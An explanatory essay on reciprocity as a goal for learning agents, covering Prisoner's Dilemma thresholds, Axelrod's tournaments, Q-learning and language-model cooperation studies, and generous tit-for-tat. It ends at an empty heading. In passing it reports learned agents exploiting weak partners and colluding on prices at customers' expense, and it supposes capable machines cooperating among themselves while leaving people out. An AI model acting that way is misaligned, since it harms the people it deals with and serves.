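# Reciprocity as a Design Goal for Learning Algorithms That Deal with People and with Each Other

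## What reciprocity is and when it pays

Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and withholding it from those who do not return it. Biologists and social scientists have long studied it to explain why unrelated individuals help each other. Computer scientists have a more practical interest in it, because their programs deal with people and other programs whose interests only partly match the programs' own. They must decide what a program should do when the other side stops helping.

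Suppose a commuter and the same self-driving car meet every morning at a junction where two busy streets narrow into one lane. If they take turns, both get through quickly. Either can save a few more seconds by edging forward out of turn, but if both do, both brake and wait, and each loses more time than they would have by taking turns. Engineers have seen milder versions of this problem on real roads. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) reports that self-driving cars that performed well among other autonomous vehicles struggled with assertive human drivers, even when those drivers only inched forward at an intersection.

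The junction is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do. Cooperating means taking the action that helps both sides, here waiting one's turn, while defecting means taking the action that gains at the other's expense. The program that drives the car is an agent, a program that chooses actions by itself. The commuter is its partner, a term that covers the other player in any interaction, human or machine, even when the two have conflicting interests.

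An agent's policy is its mapping from what it observes to what it does. "If the commuter waited yesterday, wait today" is a very simple policy. A learning agent changes its policy with experience, most often by learning from reward. After each action the program receives a number, and a training procedure makes the actions that led to higher totals more likely. The policy it learns therefore depends on what the number measures. If the number measures only the car's own travel time, the car will learn to wait only where waiting shortens its own trips in the long run.

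The commuter and the car also share the road with everyone else. A human-machine network is a set of people and machines that interact repeatedly, both among themselves and with each other. In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can deduce how such a network behaves from the people or the machines alone, because each kind of interaction affects the others. For example, a driver who discovers that self-driving cars always give way might start pushing in front of human drivers too.

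### A single round

The standard model of a two-party social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. It is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who persuaded two colleagues at the RAND Corporation to play it a hundred times in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and four numbers describe the outcome. The values below come from *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), a laboratory experiment with an AI chatbot as the partner.

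| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 30 (mutual cooperation) | S = 0 (being exploited) |
| **Player defects** | T = 37 (temptation) | P = 17 (mutual defection) |

If the partner cooperates, a player earns 37 points by defecting and 30 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player earns 17 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting earns more in both cases, so a player who cares only about the payoff will defect without needing to guess what the partner will do. If the partner reasons the same way, both defect and earn 17 each, although they could have earned 30 each by cooperating.

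Any game with T > R > P > S has this structure. Most researchers also require that 2R exceed T + S (here 60 against 37), so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. The junction fits this ordering only if drivers who push forward lose nothing worse than time. If two pushing cars would collide, giving way to a pusher is better than pushing back, and the game becomes what theorists call Chicken.

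### When the game repeats

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile because a partner can respond in later rounds to what happened in earlier ones. It does so reliably only if nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose both players know that there will be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Despite this argument, people often cooperate in long games of fixed length until the last few rounds.

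Theorists therefore usually let the game end at random. After each round, the same partners play another with probability d, the continuation probability. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − d), so d = 0.8 means five rounds on average. The same formulas apply if d is a discount factor on later payoffs. Designers of learning agents commonly discount future reward too, and the two factors multiply. If an agent multiplies the value of a reward by 0.4 for each round of delay, and the game continues with probability 0.8, the agent behaves as if d were 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

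Now let the partner follow permanent retaliation: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for good. (Game theorists call it "grim trigger".) A player who always cooperates with this partner earns R in every round, for an expected total of

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d).

A player who defects at once earns T in the first round and, since the partner never cooperates again, P in every later one:

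T + dP/(1 − d).

Cooperating is at least as good when R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d). Multiplying through by 1 − d and rearranging gives

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 7/20 = 0.35.

The numerator is what a player gains immediately by defecting, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff from exploiting the partner and the payoff from mutual defection. An expected length of just over one and a half rounds is enough to sustain cooperation. The threat is also credible, because once both sides are defecting, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone.

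This result leans on a generous assumption, namely that the player is sure the partner will start by cooperating. The exploited payoff S does not appear in the formula at all, because a player with that certainty never expects to receive it. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, set out a more demanding test. Let the player give even odds that the partner follows permanent retaliation or always defects, and let the player choose between the same two rules. The player who picks permanent retaliation earns R/(1 − d) from the first kind of partner and S + dP/(1 − d) from the second. Always defecting earns T + dP/(1 − d) and P/(1 − d). Adding up each pair, cancelling what they share and multiplying by 1 − d leaves

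R + (1 − d)S ≥ (1 − d)T + P,

and therefore

d ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S) = 24/37, or about 0.65.

Expected totals at two continuation probabilities show the difference between the thresholds.

| | Partner retaliates permanently | Partner always defects | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.5: permanent retaliation | 60 | 17 | 38.5 |
| d = 0.5: always defect | 54 | 34 | 44 |
| d = 0.8: permanent retaliation | 150 | 68 | 109 |
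| d = 0.8: always defect | 105 | 85 | 95 |

At d = 0.5, cooperation is worthwhile with a trusted partner but not with a stranger, because the player would need to put the chance that the partner reciprocates at about 74% or higher. At d = 0.8, a chance of about 27% is enough.

### Why the thresholds do not settle the matter

Passing a threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the partner always defects, the best reply is to always defect, whatever the value of d. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium (a pair of policies where neither side gains by changing its own policy alone) in every repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the folk theorem, a family of results in game theory, if future payoffs count for enough, there are equilibria with any frequency of mutual cooperation from never to always. Which equilibrium a pair reaches depends on what each side expects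 of the other.

Laboratory data support this. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. By the seventh repeated game, when participants had some practice, 14% cooperated in the first round where d was too low for any equilibrium with mutual cooperation, and 49% did where it was high enough. For the stricter threshold, the figures were 16% below it and 56% above it. Both thresholds help predict cooperation, but close to half of the experienced players still defected in the first round of games above the stricter one.

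How far a game clears that test seems to matter more than whether it clears it at all. Three of the pooled games had d = 0.875. In the one whose stricter threshold was 0.4, 86% of participants cooperated in the first round. In the other two, that threshold was 0.8, and the rates were 30% and 35%. Designers therefore have reason to be wary of settings that pass by only a few hundredths.

The stricter threshold has more than one justification. Spagnolo, Blonski and Ockenfels, in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proposed it on the basis of axioms about which equilibrium players should select, and found that it predicted behaviour in an experiment well. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, then showed that the same threshold guarantees a "semi-grim" equilibrium, in which players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, and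 choose at random after any round in which only one side defected. At the threshold, with the payoffs above, a semi-grim player cooperates after such a round with probability 17/24, whether the defector was the partner or the player. A high rate of cooperation therefore doesn't prove reciprocity, since two semi-grim players can cooperate round after round even though neither responds differently to having been cheated than to having cheated.

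### Three rules and Axelrod's tournaments

Permanent retaliation is among the oldest reciprocal rules. A player who follows it cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), John Nash described it in the early 1950s, in comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. No rule can punish defection more harshly, but even an accidental defection ends cooperation for good.

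Tit-for-tat is milder. It cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, so a partner who returns to cooperation gets cooperation back one round later. With the payoffs above, a selfish partner has reason to keep cooperating with it at the same threshold as before, 0.35. Alternating between defection and cooperation stops being worthwhile at a lower threshold, 7/30.

A player using win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move if its own payoff was good (37 or 30) and switches if it was bad (17 or 0), so it cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed the strategy, one of several attempts to improve on tit-for-tat after it had become famous.

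Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. Axelrod sent the results to the entrants of a second tournament, which drew 63 programs, and tit-for-tat won again. It never outscored its partner in any match, because it never defects more often than its partner does. Its high total came from many long runs of mutual cooperation. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, it does not try to outscore its partner, and it is simple enough for others to understand.

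Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original Fortran programs and reran the contest 25,000 times with different random numbers. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the reruns, so luck played some part in its original win. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen, which checks every 25 moves whether the partner seems random or hostile, won 31%. The field was also friendly, with programs cooperating in 75% of their moves on average, and many entrants had written theirs with tit-for-tat in mind. When Knight and colleagues added a 1% chance that a move flips by mistake, tit-for-tat fell behind Borufsen's program, which came only tenth.

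They then mixed the old entries with more than 200 newer ones. No original program finished above sixteenth, and eight of the top ten were produced by automated training. These trained programs cooperated with strong partners and appeared to exploit weak ones. An agent that learns to maximise its score against a varied population may well learn to reciprocate, but it can also learn to exploit weak partners.

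The tournaments also favored reciprocity by making the future count heavily. Axelrod's payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, which put the two thresholds at 0.5 and 0.6. The rules of the second tournament announced a 0.346% chance of ending after each move, a continuation probability above 0.996. Tit-for-tat succeeded where the future counted for almost everything, which is very different from the situation of a car that meets a given driver twice a year.

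### Reputation, altruism and shared reward

All three rules are forms of direct reciprocity, in which a player treats a partner according to how that partner has treated the player. In indirect reciprocity, the player's behaviour depends on how the partner has treated others, usually through reputation. The commuter who lets a car in because that model of car is courteous to everybody is practising indirect reciprocity. As *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* explains, direct reciprocity requires players to remember each past partner accurately, which becomes hard in a large population. Reputation can replace that memory, and it gives people a reason to behave well toward someone they will probably never meet again. Indirect reciprocity is also more complex. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* describes two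 rules that a community needs, one for how to act toward people of good and bad standing and another for how each action changes the standing of the person who took it.

Altruism here means giving up some of one's own payoff to help the other side, whatever the other side does. The difference from reciprocity matters when the partner is selfish. With d = 0.8, always defecting against an unconditional cooperator earns the partner an expected 185 points, more than the 150 it would earn by cooperating. Always defecting against tit-for-tat earns only 105.

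Working for a shared reward is also different from reciprocity. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish pure common interest, where whatever raises one party's payoff raises the other's, from mixed motives, where interests partly conflict. A designer who controls both agents can turn mixed motives into common interest by giving each agent the sum of the two payoffs. Each then receives 60 if both cooperate, 37 if only one defects and 34 if both defect. Cooperating is now the better move whatever the other agent does, so the dilemma disappears without either agent having to reciprocate.

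At the junction, the designer controls only the car, and the commuter still counts only their own minutes. A car that maximises the sum in each round will keep giving way to a commuter who never does, because giving way makes the sum 37 rather than 34. The commuter cannot distinguish this car from an altruist.

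## Deciding whether an agent should reciprocate

A designer has to choose a goal for an agent before working out how to build it. The case for reciprocity has five premises:

1. Agents that meet usually serve different owners, whose interests only partly match.
2. Their designers cannot assume that partners will be benevolent.
3. Agents that learn only from their own reward often end in mutual defection.
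4. Agents that cooperate unconditionally invite exploitation.
5. A reciprocating agent makes cooperation pay for a selfish partner, without a central authority.

If all five conditions hold, reciprocity is a better goal than pure selfishness or unconditional kindness, though a contract or a traffic light may still work better.

### Sen's case for open systems

The computer scientist Sandip Sen made an early version of this argument about open systems, where programs with different designs and goals meet and nobody controls them all. In *Reciprocity* (1996), he admired tit-for-tat but thought it relied on unrealistic assumptions. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both players face the same choice with the same stakes in every round. In most real exchanges, one side makes the effort and the other benefits, and favours differ in size. A might spend five minutes collecting B's photographs, then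 ask B for a two-hour lift to the airport. Tit-for-tat has no way to compare the two favours. It also has to start by cooperating, because two players who begin by refusing and then copy each other will refuse forever.

Sen's alternative is to keep accounts. The agent tracks its balance B with each partner, which is everything the partner's help has saved it minus everything it has spent on helping that partner. When the partner asks for a favour that would cost the agent C, the agent agrees with probability

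P(help) = 1 / (1 + exp((C − β·C_avg − B) / τ)).

Here C_avg is the average cost of the agent's tasks, β sets its generosity towards strangers, and τ sets how gradually the probability of helping falls as the cost rises. Sen used β = 0.5 and τ = 0.75 in a delivery problem where an average job costs about 4 units. With these values, the agent helps a stranger half the time if the favour costs 2 units, 79% of the time if it costs 1 unit, and about 6% of the time if it costs 4. If the partner already owes the agent 4 units, the agent grants a 1-unit favour 2% of the time. If the agent owes the partner 4 units, it accepts a 4-unit request 94% of the time. Because the agent sometimes helps strangers, cooperation can begin before anyone owes anything.

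In the main simulations, 100 agents delivered parcels from a depot along four roads. An agent already going down a road could take another agent's parcel too, often adding less distance than the other agent would have travelled to deliver it. Agents that always agreed to help travelled about a third less than agents that worked alone, and groups of reciprocators reduced their travel by nearly as much.

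Sen then added selfish agents that asked for help but never gave it. With 500 deliveries each, the selfish agents did better than agents working alone but worse than the reciprocators. With only a few deliveries each, they did better than the reciprocators too. A reciprocator stops helping a selfish agent that owes it too much, but reciprocators can go on helping each other indefinitely. The rule therefore works only if relationships are long and agents can recognise each other. A selfish agent that could return under a new name would start again with a balance of zero.

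Tit-for-tat agents had slightly lower average costs than agents using Sen's rule, by less than 5%. The accounts made the division of work fairer, since under tit-for-tat some agents did much more than others. Sen concluded that reciprocating is in every agent's interest, but the experiment was too narrow to show this. Its only uncooperative agents never helped anyone, and a partner that helped just enough to stay in credit would have been a harder test. Sen also assumed that each favour saved the recipient more than it cost the helper, and that both sides agreed on the cost.

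Dafoe and colleagues start from a similar view of the problem in their 2020 research agenda. They distinguish "vertical" coordination, between a person and the machine that works for them, from "horizontal" coordination, among several parties whose preferences all count. They argue that AI research had neglected the horizontal kind. In machine-learning papers, between 10% and 15% of multi-agent citations were to research on games of pure conflict, such as chess and Go, compared with 2% in economics. But the agenda doesn't single out reciprocity. It treats tit-for-tat as one norm that can support cooperation, alongside commitments, reputation systems and legal authority.

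### Do selfish learners end in mutual defection?

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of learning algorithms with pairs of people in the same repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. A player earned 50 for defecting against a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating with a defector. The study used three values of R, the reward for mutual cooperation, and four values of d, the continuation probability (for the algorithms, an equivalent discount factor). The human data came from earlier laboratory studies and 240 new participants.

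The algorithms used Q-learning, one of the simplest ways to learn from reward. Each kept a table estimating the long-run payoff of each action after each possible outcome of the previous round. After every round, it updated one entry:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (payoff + d × best estimate for the next round).

Each algorithm chose almost at random at first, then increasingly took the action with the higher estimate. The researchers trained 1,000 pairs for each game. Each pair trained until neither algorithm had changed its policy for 100 million rounds, up to a limit of a billion rounds in total. The researchers then measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds.

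| Cooperation rate: people / algorithms | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.5 | 8% / 0% | 21% / 0% | 45% / 3% |
| d = 0.75 | 19% / 0% | 60% / 0.4% | 68% / 31% |
| d = 0.9 | 36% / 9% | 80% / 39% | 89% / 66% |
| d = 0.95 | 52% / 38% | 83% / 55% | 88% / 60% |

People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve games, although the difference was not statistically significant in four of them. The gap was widest at d = 0.75 and R = 40, where d is above both thresholds for cooperation (0.4 and about 0.61). In that game, people cooperated 60% of the time and the algorithms almost never did, probably because each algorithm started out with a partner that moved at random. Against such a partner, defecting earns 37.5 points a round on average and cooperating earns 26, and nothing the learner does affects the partner's next move.

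The premise holds well where cooperation is hard to sustain, but not in general. Algorithms that explored much more during training cooperated 85% and 91% of the time in the two most favourable games, slightly more than people did. At d = 0.9 and R = 40, however, the extra exploration cut cooperation from 39% to about 20%. In other research, Q-learners have learned to cooperate in keeping prices high, at customers' expense.

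Even when the algorithms cooperated, they often weren't reciprocating. In the four games with R of at least 40 and d of at least 0.9, tit-for-tat and permanent retaliation made up 83% to 95% of people's estimated strategies. The algorithms more often learned win-stay-lose-shift or a rule that Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift-lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected. Two algorithms that follow this rule alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A partner can also easily exploit it by always defecting, which at R = 48 earns the partner 37.5 points a round, compared with 36.5 for joining in the alternation.

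When the researchers regularly reshuffled the pairs within groups of ten, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared and permanent retaliation became the main cooperative strategy. Cooperation stayed below 10% in all but two of the games. A designer who wants reciprocity therefore can't count on selfish training to produce it, even in games where it would benefit the agents.

Q-learners start with no knowledge of the game, whereas agents built on language models have been trained on a lot of text about social dilemmas. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six such agents, using models from 2024 and 2025, in four social dilemmas. The newer models nearly always defected in single rounds. The researchers had told each agent to maximise its own points, so the result shows how capable agents act when given a selfish goal and can't tell us how they treat people by default.

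The same experiment supports the premise about unconditional cooperators. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the single-round games and earned less than it would have if everyone had defected. It died out in a simulated population where better-scoring models gradually replaced the others. Experiments with people also support the premise, since many exploit machines they expect to be benevolent.

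### Alternatives to reciprocity

Giving both agents a shared reward removes the dilemma in theory, but they still have to learn what to do. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents in a game called Cleanup, where apples grow in an orchard only if an agent leaves it to clean a river. Each agent received the average of the two agents' rewards. In all ten runs, one agent cleaned the river while the other only picked apples.

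This division of labour was inefficient, though such divisions need not be bad. The pairs collected 42% less than agents that Wei and colleagues had designed to value both altruism and fairness. Under shared reward, an agent is also rewarded for its partner's work, so it struggles to learn which of its own actions helped. Still, shared reward is the natural first choice when one owner runs all the agents. It works even if two agents meet only once, and no one has to track what each agent has done for the others.

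Built-in altruism and fairness need less control, because a designer can give them to one agent alone. Wei and colleagues had each agent maximise

u = (α·r_self^ρ + (1 − α)·r_other^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where r_self and r_other are the two agents' expected future rewards, α is the weight on the agent's own reward, and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. With α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, both agents learned to clean in nine runs out of ten.

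These agents had partners with the same preferences, and a selfish partner would be a different case. With those settings, an equal split of 5 points each has a value of 5 to the agent. Keeping 8 and leaving the partner 2 is worth only 3.2, but keeping 2 and leaving the partner 8 is worth about 5.5, so the agent prefers the smaller share of that split to an equal one. Wei and colleagues also report that their agents tended not to punish free riders. The agent also has to know its partner's rewards, which an outside partner may hide or misreport. Altruism is still the better goal when the partner, such as a child crossing the road, can't return a favour.

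Binding commitments can solve the dilemma in a single round. Dafoe and colleagues point out that only one player needs to commit to cooperating if and only if the other does. With the payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 from the junction example, the other player then earns 30 by cooperating and 17 by defecting. An unconditional promise to cooperate would not work, because the other player could still defect and earn 37. Making the conditional promise credible is difficult, because the other player has to be able to verify it and the player who made it has to be unable to back out.

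A contract achieves the same thing by changing the payoffs. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay that cooperator 18 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 19 points instead of 37, less than the 30 for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 18 instead of 0, more than the 17 for mutual defection. Cooperation is now the better move whatever the partner does. Players can also hand the decision to a trusted mediator whose public plan is to cooperate for both if both delegate and to defect on behalf of anyone who delegates alone. Delegating never earns a player less than acting alone.

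Tewolde and colleagues compared these arrangements using the same language-model agents. On their scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single round, no help | 0.07 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Changing partners, with a record of each partner's recent rounds | 0.32 |
| Changing partners, with records of past partners' histories too | 0.23 |
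| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

Contracts and mediators did best, and reciprocity through reputation did poorly. The agents even cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. When better-scoring models could replace weaker ones, repeated play rose to 0.99, about the same as contracts and mediators, without anyone to enforce promises. The comparison favours contracts and mediators in one respect, because the experimenters guaranteed that every payment and every mediator's plan would take effect, and outside a laboratory someone has to provide that guarantee.

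Outside enforcement doesn't need the players' consent. A city can put a traffic light at the junction and fine drivers who ignore it. In the example, a fine worth more than 17 points makes waiting one's turn the better choice whatever the other driver does. Enforcement works even for drivers who will never meet again, and it protects people who can't retaliate. However, it requires an authority that can detect and punish violations and that the parties have reason to trust.

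Rules of this kind sometimes develop from reciprocity. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of file-sharing networks, where users may at first refuse to share with people who don't share. The network can later make this a formal rule by limiting the service non-sharers receive.

### Objections

Reciprocity protects only those who can offer or withhold something of value. This matters most for people dealing with machines far more capable than themselves. Suppose that helping a person costs a machine c points each round, that the person's help is worth b points to it, and that the person will stop helping for good after one refusal. By continuing to help, the machine earns (b − c)/(1 − d) in total. By stopping, it earns b once and nothing after that. Continuing therefore pays only if

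d ≥ c/b.

If c is 5 and b is 10, the continuation probability has to be at least 0.5. If b falls to 6, it has to be at least 0.83, and if b falls to 5 or below, no probability is high enough. Very capable machines might still benefit enough from each other to cooperate among themselves, leaving people out.

One reply is that a designer can build in the rule instead of leaving the machine to calculate whether reciprocating benefits it, so that it returns cooperation even to someone with little to offer. That helps, but any later training for reward would push against the rule, and owners would have a reason to prefer machines without it. Another reply is that people can bargain together. A single customer may have nothing that a machine needs, while a government can control its electricity supply or its permission to operate. This reply relies on outside enforcement, which works only while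 people keep that control. The objection succeeds against reciprocity as a safeguard for the weaker side, but not against reciprocity between rough equals.

Dafoe and colleagues argue that research on cooperation will do more good than harm even if it also makes agents better at coercion, partly because gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when both sides have them. That reason does not hold if only one side gets better at coercion.

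Many people may also find it unacceptable for a machine to retaliate against a person. *Reciprocity* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) defines reciprocating as returning good in proportion to the good received, or retaliating in proportion to harm. A designer can keep the first part and limit the second to withholding favours. In Cleanup, for example, an agent can stop cleaning the river for a partner that never cleans, rather than attack that partner with a beam that deducts 50 points. A self-driving car could likewise stop giving up its turn to a driver who never returns the favour, but it should not block the driver's way or brake sharply as punishment.

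Withholding a favour from someone who hasn't returned one can still be unfair. Philosophers disagree about whether people owe a return for every benefit they receive or only for those they asked for, so the commuter, who never asked the car to wait, may owe nothing. Withholding can also be dangerous, for instance when the favour is medical help or room to stop safely. In such cases, the agent should help regardless of what the person has done before.

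The objection about personal assistants is that an assistant should help its user without expecting favours in return. An assistant that put less effort into a report because its user had been rude would be doing its job badly. Dafoe and colleagues describe the relationship between assistant and user as vertical. If the assistant's goals match its user's, the two have no conflict of interest for reciprocity to manage. But the same assistant may also negotiate with other people's assistants over meeting times or prices. It can reasonably reciprocate with them on its user's behalf, as long as it doesn't apply the same rule to the user.

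### When the goal fits

Reciprocity is a reasonable goal for an agent when:

- the agent and its partner serve different owners, so no designer can give them a shared reward;
- they will meet often enough for the future to matter, which in a group means, as Sen (2002), in *Believing others*, put it, that agents stay for a long time or membership changes slowly;
- the agent can recognise its partner, observe what the partner did, and judge the cost of a favour roughly as the partner would;
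- the partner can offer or withhold something worth more to the agent than its own help costs;
- the agent can withhold help without endangering anyone or failing in a duty to the partner;
- a contract or an outside authority is unavailable, or would cost more than it is worth.

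## Choosing when to return, punish and forgive

A designer who has chosen reciprocity as the goal still needs a rule that specifies the agent's opening move, what it treats as a defection, how many past rounds it considers, how strongly it responds, and how it returns to cooperating after a breakdown. Tit-for-tat specifies all five, and it works well as long as every move comes out the way the player intended.

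### The opening move

Tit-for-tat players copy each other's last move, so if only one of them opens with defection, they take turns exploiting each other for the rest of the game. An agent that meets strangers should therefore open with cooperation if enough of them are likely to reciprocate. The threshold is about 27% with the payoffs from the junction example (37, 30, 17 and 0) and a continuation probability of 0.8.

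In many tasks, an agent can hedge by cooperating partially. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar gave each participant and a programmed partner ten coins per round. Each coin was worth twice as much to the recipient as to the giver. The program gave six coins in the first round because people rarely start by giving everything they have. In an earlier study with four coins, only 6% of participants gave all four at the start. The researchers acknowledged that six was somewhat arbitrary.

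### What mistakes do to tit-for-tat

Now suppose each move flips with probability e, so that a player who means to cooperate sometimes defects, and vice versa. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and A defects by accident, B copies the defection in the next round while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They keep swapping roles until another mistake, which is as likely to produce mutual defection as to restore cooperation. Over a long game, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible outcomes. Each player cooperates half the time and earns an average of 21 points a round instead of 30.

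Making mistakes rarer only delays the first one. That may be enough in a game of five rounds, but in a very long game the cooperation rate still falls to one half under tit-for-tat, and even lower under permanent retaliation. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low error rates.

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity. Suppose that after a defection the agent plans to cooperate anyway with probability g. Game theorists call this rule generous tit-for-tat. After a partner's cooperation, the agent plans to cooperate and succeeds with probability 1 − e. After a partner's defection, it can end up cooperating in two ways: it forgives and makes no mistake, or it means to retaliate and slips. The total probability is

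q = g(1 − e) + (1 − g)e.

Let x be the share of rounds in which each of two such players cooperates in the long run. That share has to reproduce itself from one round to the next:

x = x(1 − e) + (1 − x)q, and therefore x = q/(q + e).

With a 5% error rate, the formula gives the cooperation rates below. The last column shows what a partner that always defects would earn if there were no errors.

| Chance of forgiving (g) | Cooperation rate | Points per round for each player | Points per round for a constant defector |
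|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 21.0 | 17.0 |
| 1/3 | 0.88 | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| 0.65 | 0.93 | 28.4 | 30.0 |

A little forgiveness brings most of the benefit, and even g = 0.1 raises the cooperation rate to 0.74. If no further mistakes happen, one accidental defection sets off (1 − g)/g retaliations on average before a player forgives it. That average is nine at g = 0.1, two at g = 1/3 and about 0.5 at g = 0.65, so raising g further gains little.

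### The price of forgiveness

Forgiveness also pays defectors. Without errors, a partner that always defects earns 37 points when the agent forgives and 17 when it doesn't, or

37g + 17(1 − g) = 17 + 20g

a round on average. This reaches 30, the payoff from mutual cooperation, at g = 0.65. Above that level, a selfish partner does better by never cooperating.

The highest safe value of g is lower in practice. If the game continues with probability d, cooperating does at least as well as constant defection only when d ≥ 0.35/(1 − g). For g = 1/3, d has to be at least 0.525, and for d = 0.8, g can't exceed about 0.56. Errors also lower the limit on g, because a partner that tries to cooperate still suffers some retaliation. In an endless game with a 5% error rate, defecting starts to do better than cooperating at g = 0.58, so an agent with g = 0.65 could be exploited.

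*Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of how strategies spread in populations, gives a general limit for rare errors. It credits the formula to Molander and uses it to explain where generosity stopped growing in a simulation by Nowak and Sigmund:

g = min[1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)].

The expression with R − S gives the limit on g for deterring a partner from defecting once and then returning to cooperation. Such a partner gains T − R at first and then, with probability 1 − g, loses R − S when the agent retaliates. The expression with T − P gives the limit for deterring constant defection. The lower limit applies, because g must deter both. The junction payoffs give 0.77 for a single defection and 0.65 for constant defection, so the limit is 0.65. Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give 1/3 and 1/2, so the limit is the often-quoted one-third.

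Nowak and Sigmund's simulation began with 100 random rules, each defined by the chance of cooperating after a cooperation and after a defection. Rules with higher scores became more common. The review repeats the simulation with 225 evenly spaced rules and Axelrod's payoffs. Defectors spread first by exploiting the most generous players. When few generous players remained, a small surviving group of near-tit-for-tat players took over because they could still cooperate with each other. More forgiving rules then gradually displaced them, until the most common rule forgave 36% of defections.

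Forgiveness succeeded only after strict retaliation had eliminated the defectors, so the right g depends on who the partners are. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reaches the same conclusion for games in which players take turns. Even where cooperation is valuable, forgiveness fails in a population dominated by exploiters. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) compared a much wider set of rules and found that generous ones did best in evolving populations, although the most successful were not too generous.

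An agent that deals with several partners at once may need a higher g. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, found that direct reciprocity requires more forgiveness when a player's experience with one partner affects how it treats another.

### How much history to keep

Random forgiveness is useful because a partner can't predict it. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, also survives isolated mistakes, but a partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers it. That partner earns 37 when it defects and 30 when it cooperates, an average of 33.5. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) says that generous tit-for-tat avoids this trade-off between tolerating mistakes and being exploited by forgiving at random.

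Keeping a longer record has a similar drawback. Suppose the agent retaliates only if the partner defected at least three times in the last ten rounds. With a 5% error rate, a partner that always means to cooperate reaches three defections in only about 1% of ten-round stretches. But a partner that knows the rule can deliberately defect twice in every ten rounds and usually avoid retaliation.

Win-stay-lose-shift recovers from mistakes using only the previous round's result and no randomness. If A defects by accident, both players defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. With a 5% error rate, a pair cooperates about 86% of the time. A constant defector gets cooperation every other round and earns 27 points on average, so exploiting this rule isn't worthwhile at the junction. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (Dal Bó and Pujals, 2012) proves that the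 rule can resist invasion by any mix of competitors if players are patient, mistakes are rare enough and the invading group is small enough.

People don't seem to use win-stay-lose-shift. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 participants play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with a continuation probability of 7/8. In most sessions, the computer flipped one move in eight. The researchers found no sign of the strategy, even where it was an equilibrium. They suspected that people find it odd to cooperate right after both sides have defected.

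Instead, many people waited before retaliating. In the game where cooperating gave the partner four times what it cost, participants overlooked a partner's first defection 42% of the time when there were no errors, 77% when errors flipped one move in sixteen, and 66% when they flipped one in eight. Across the experiment, 65% of participants used rules based on more than the previous round when errors were possible, and 28% did when they were not. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one successful replication of the study. An agent that retaliates after the first defection will therefore do so sooner than many of the people it meets.

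### How strongly to respond

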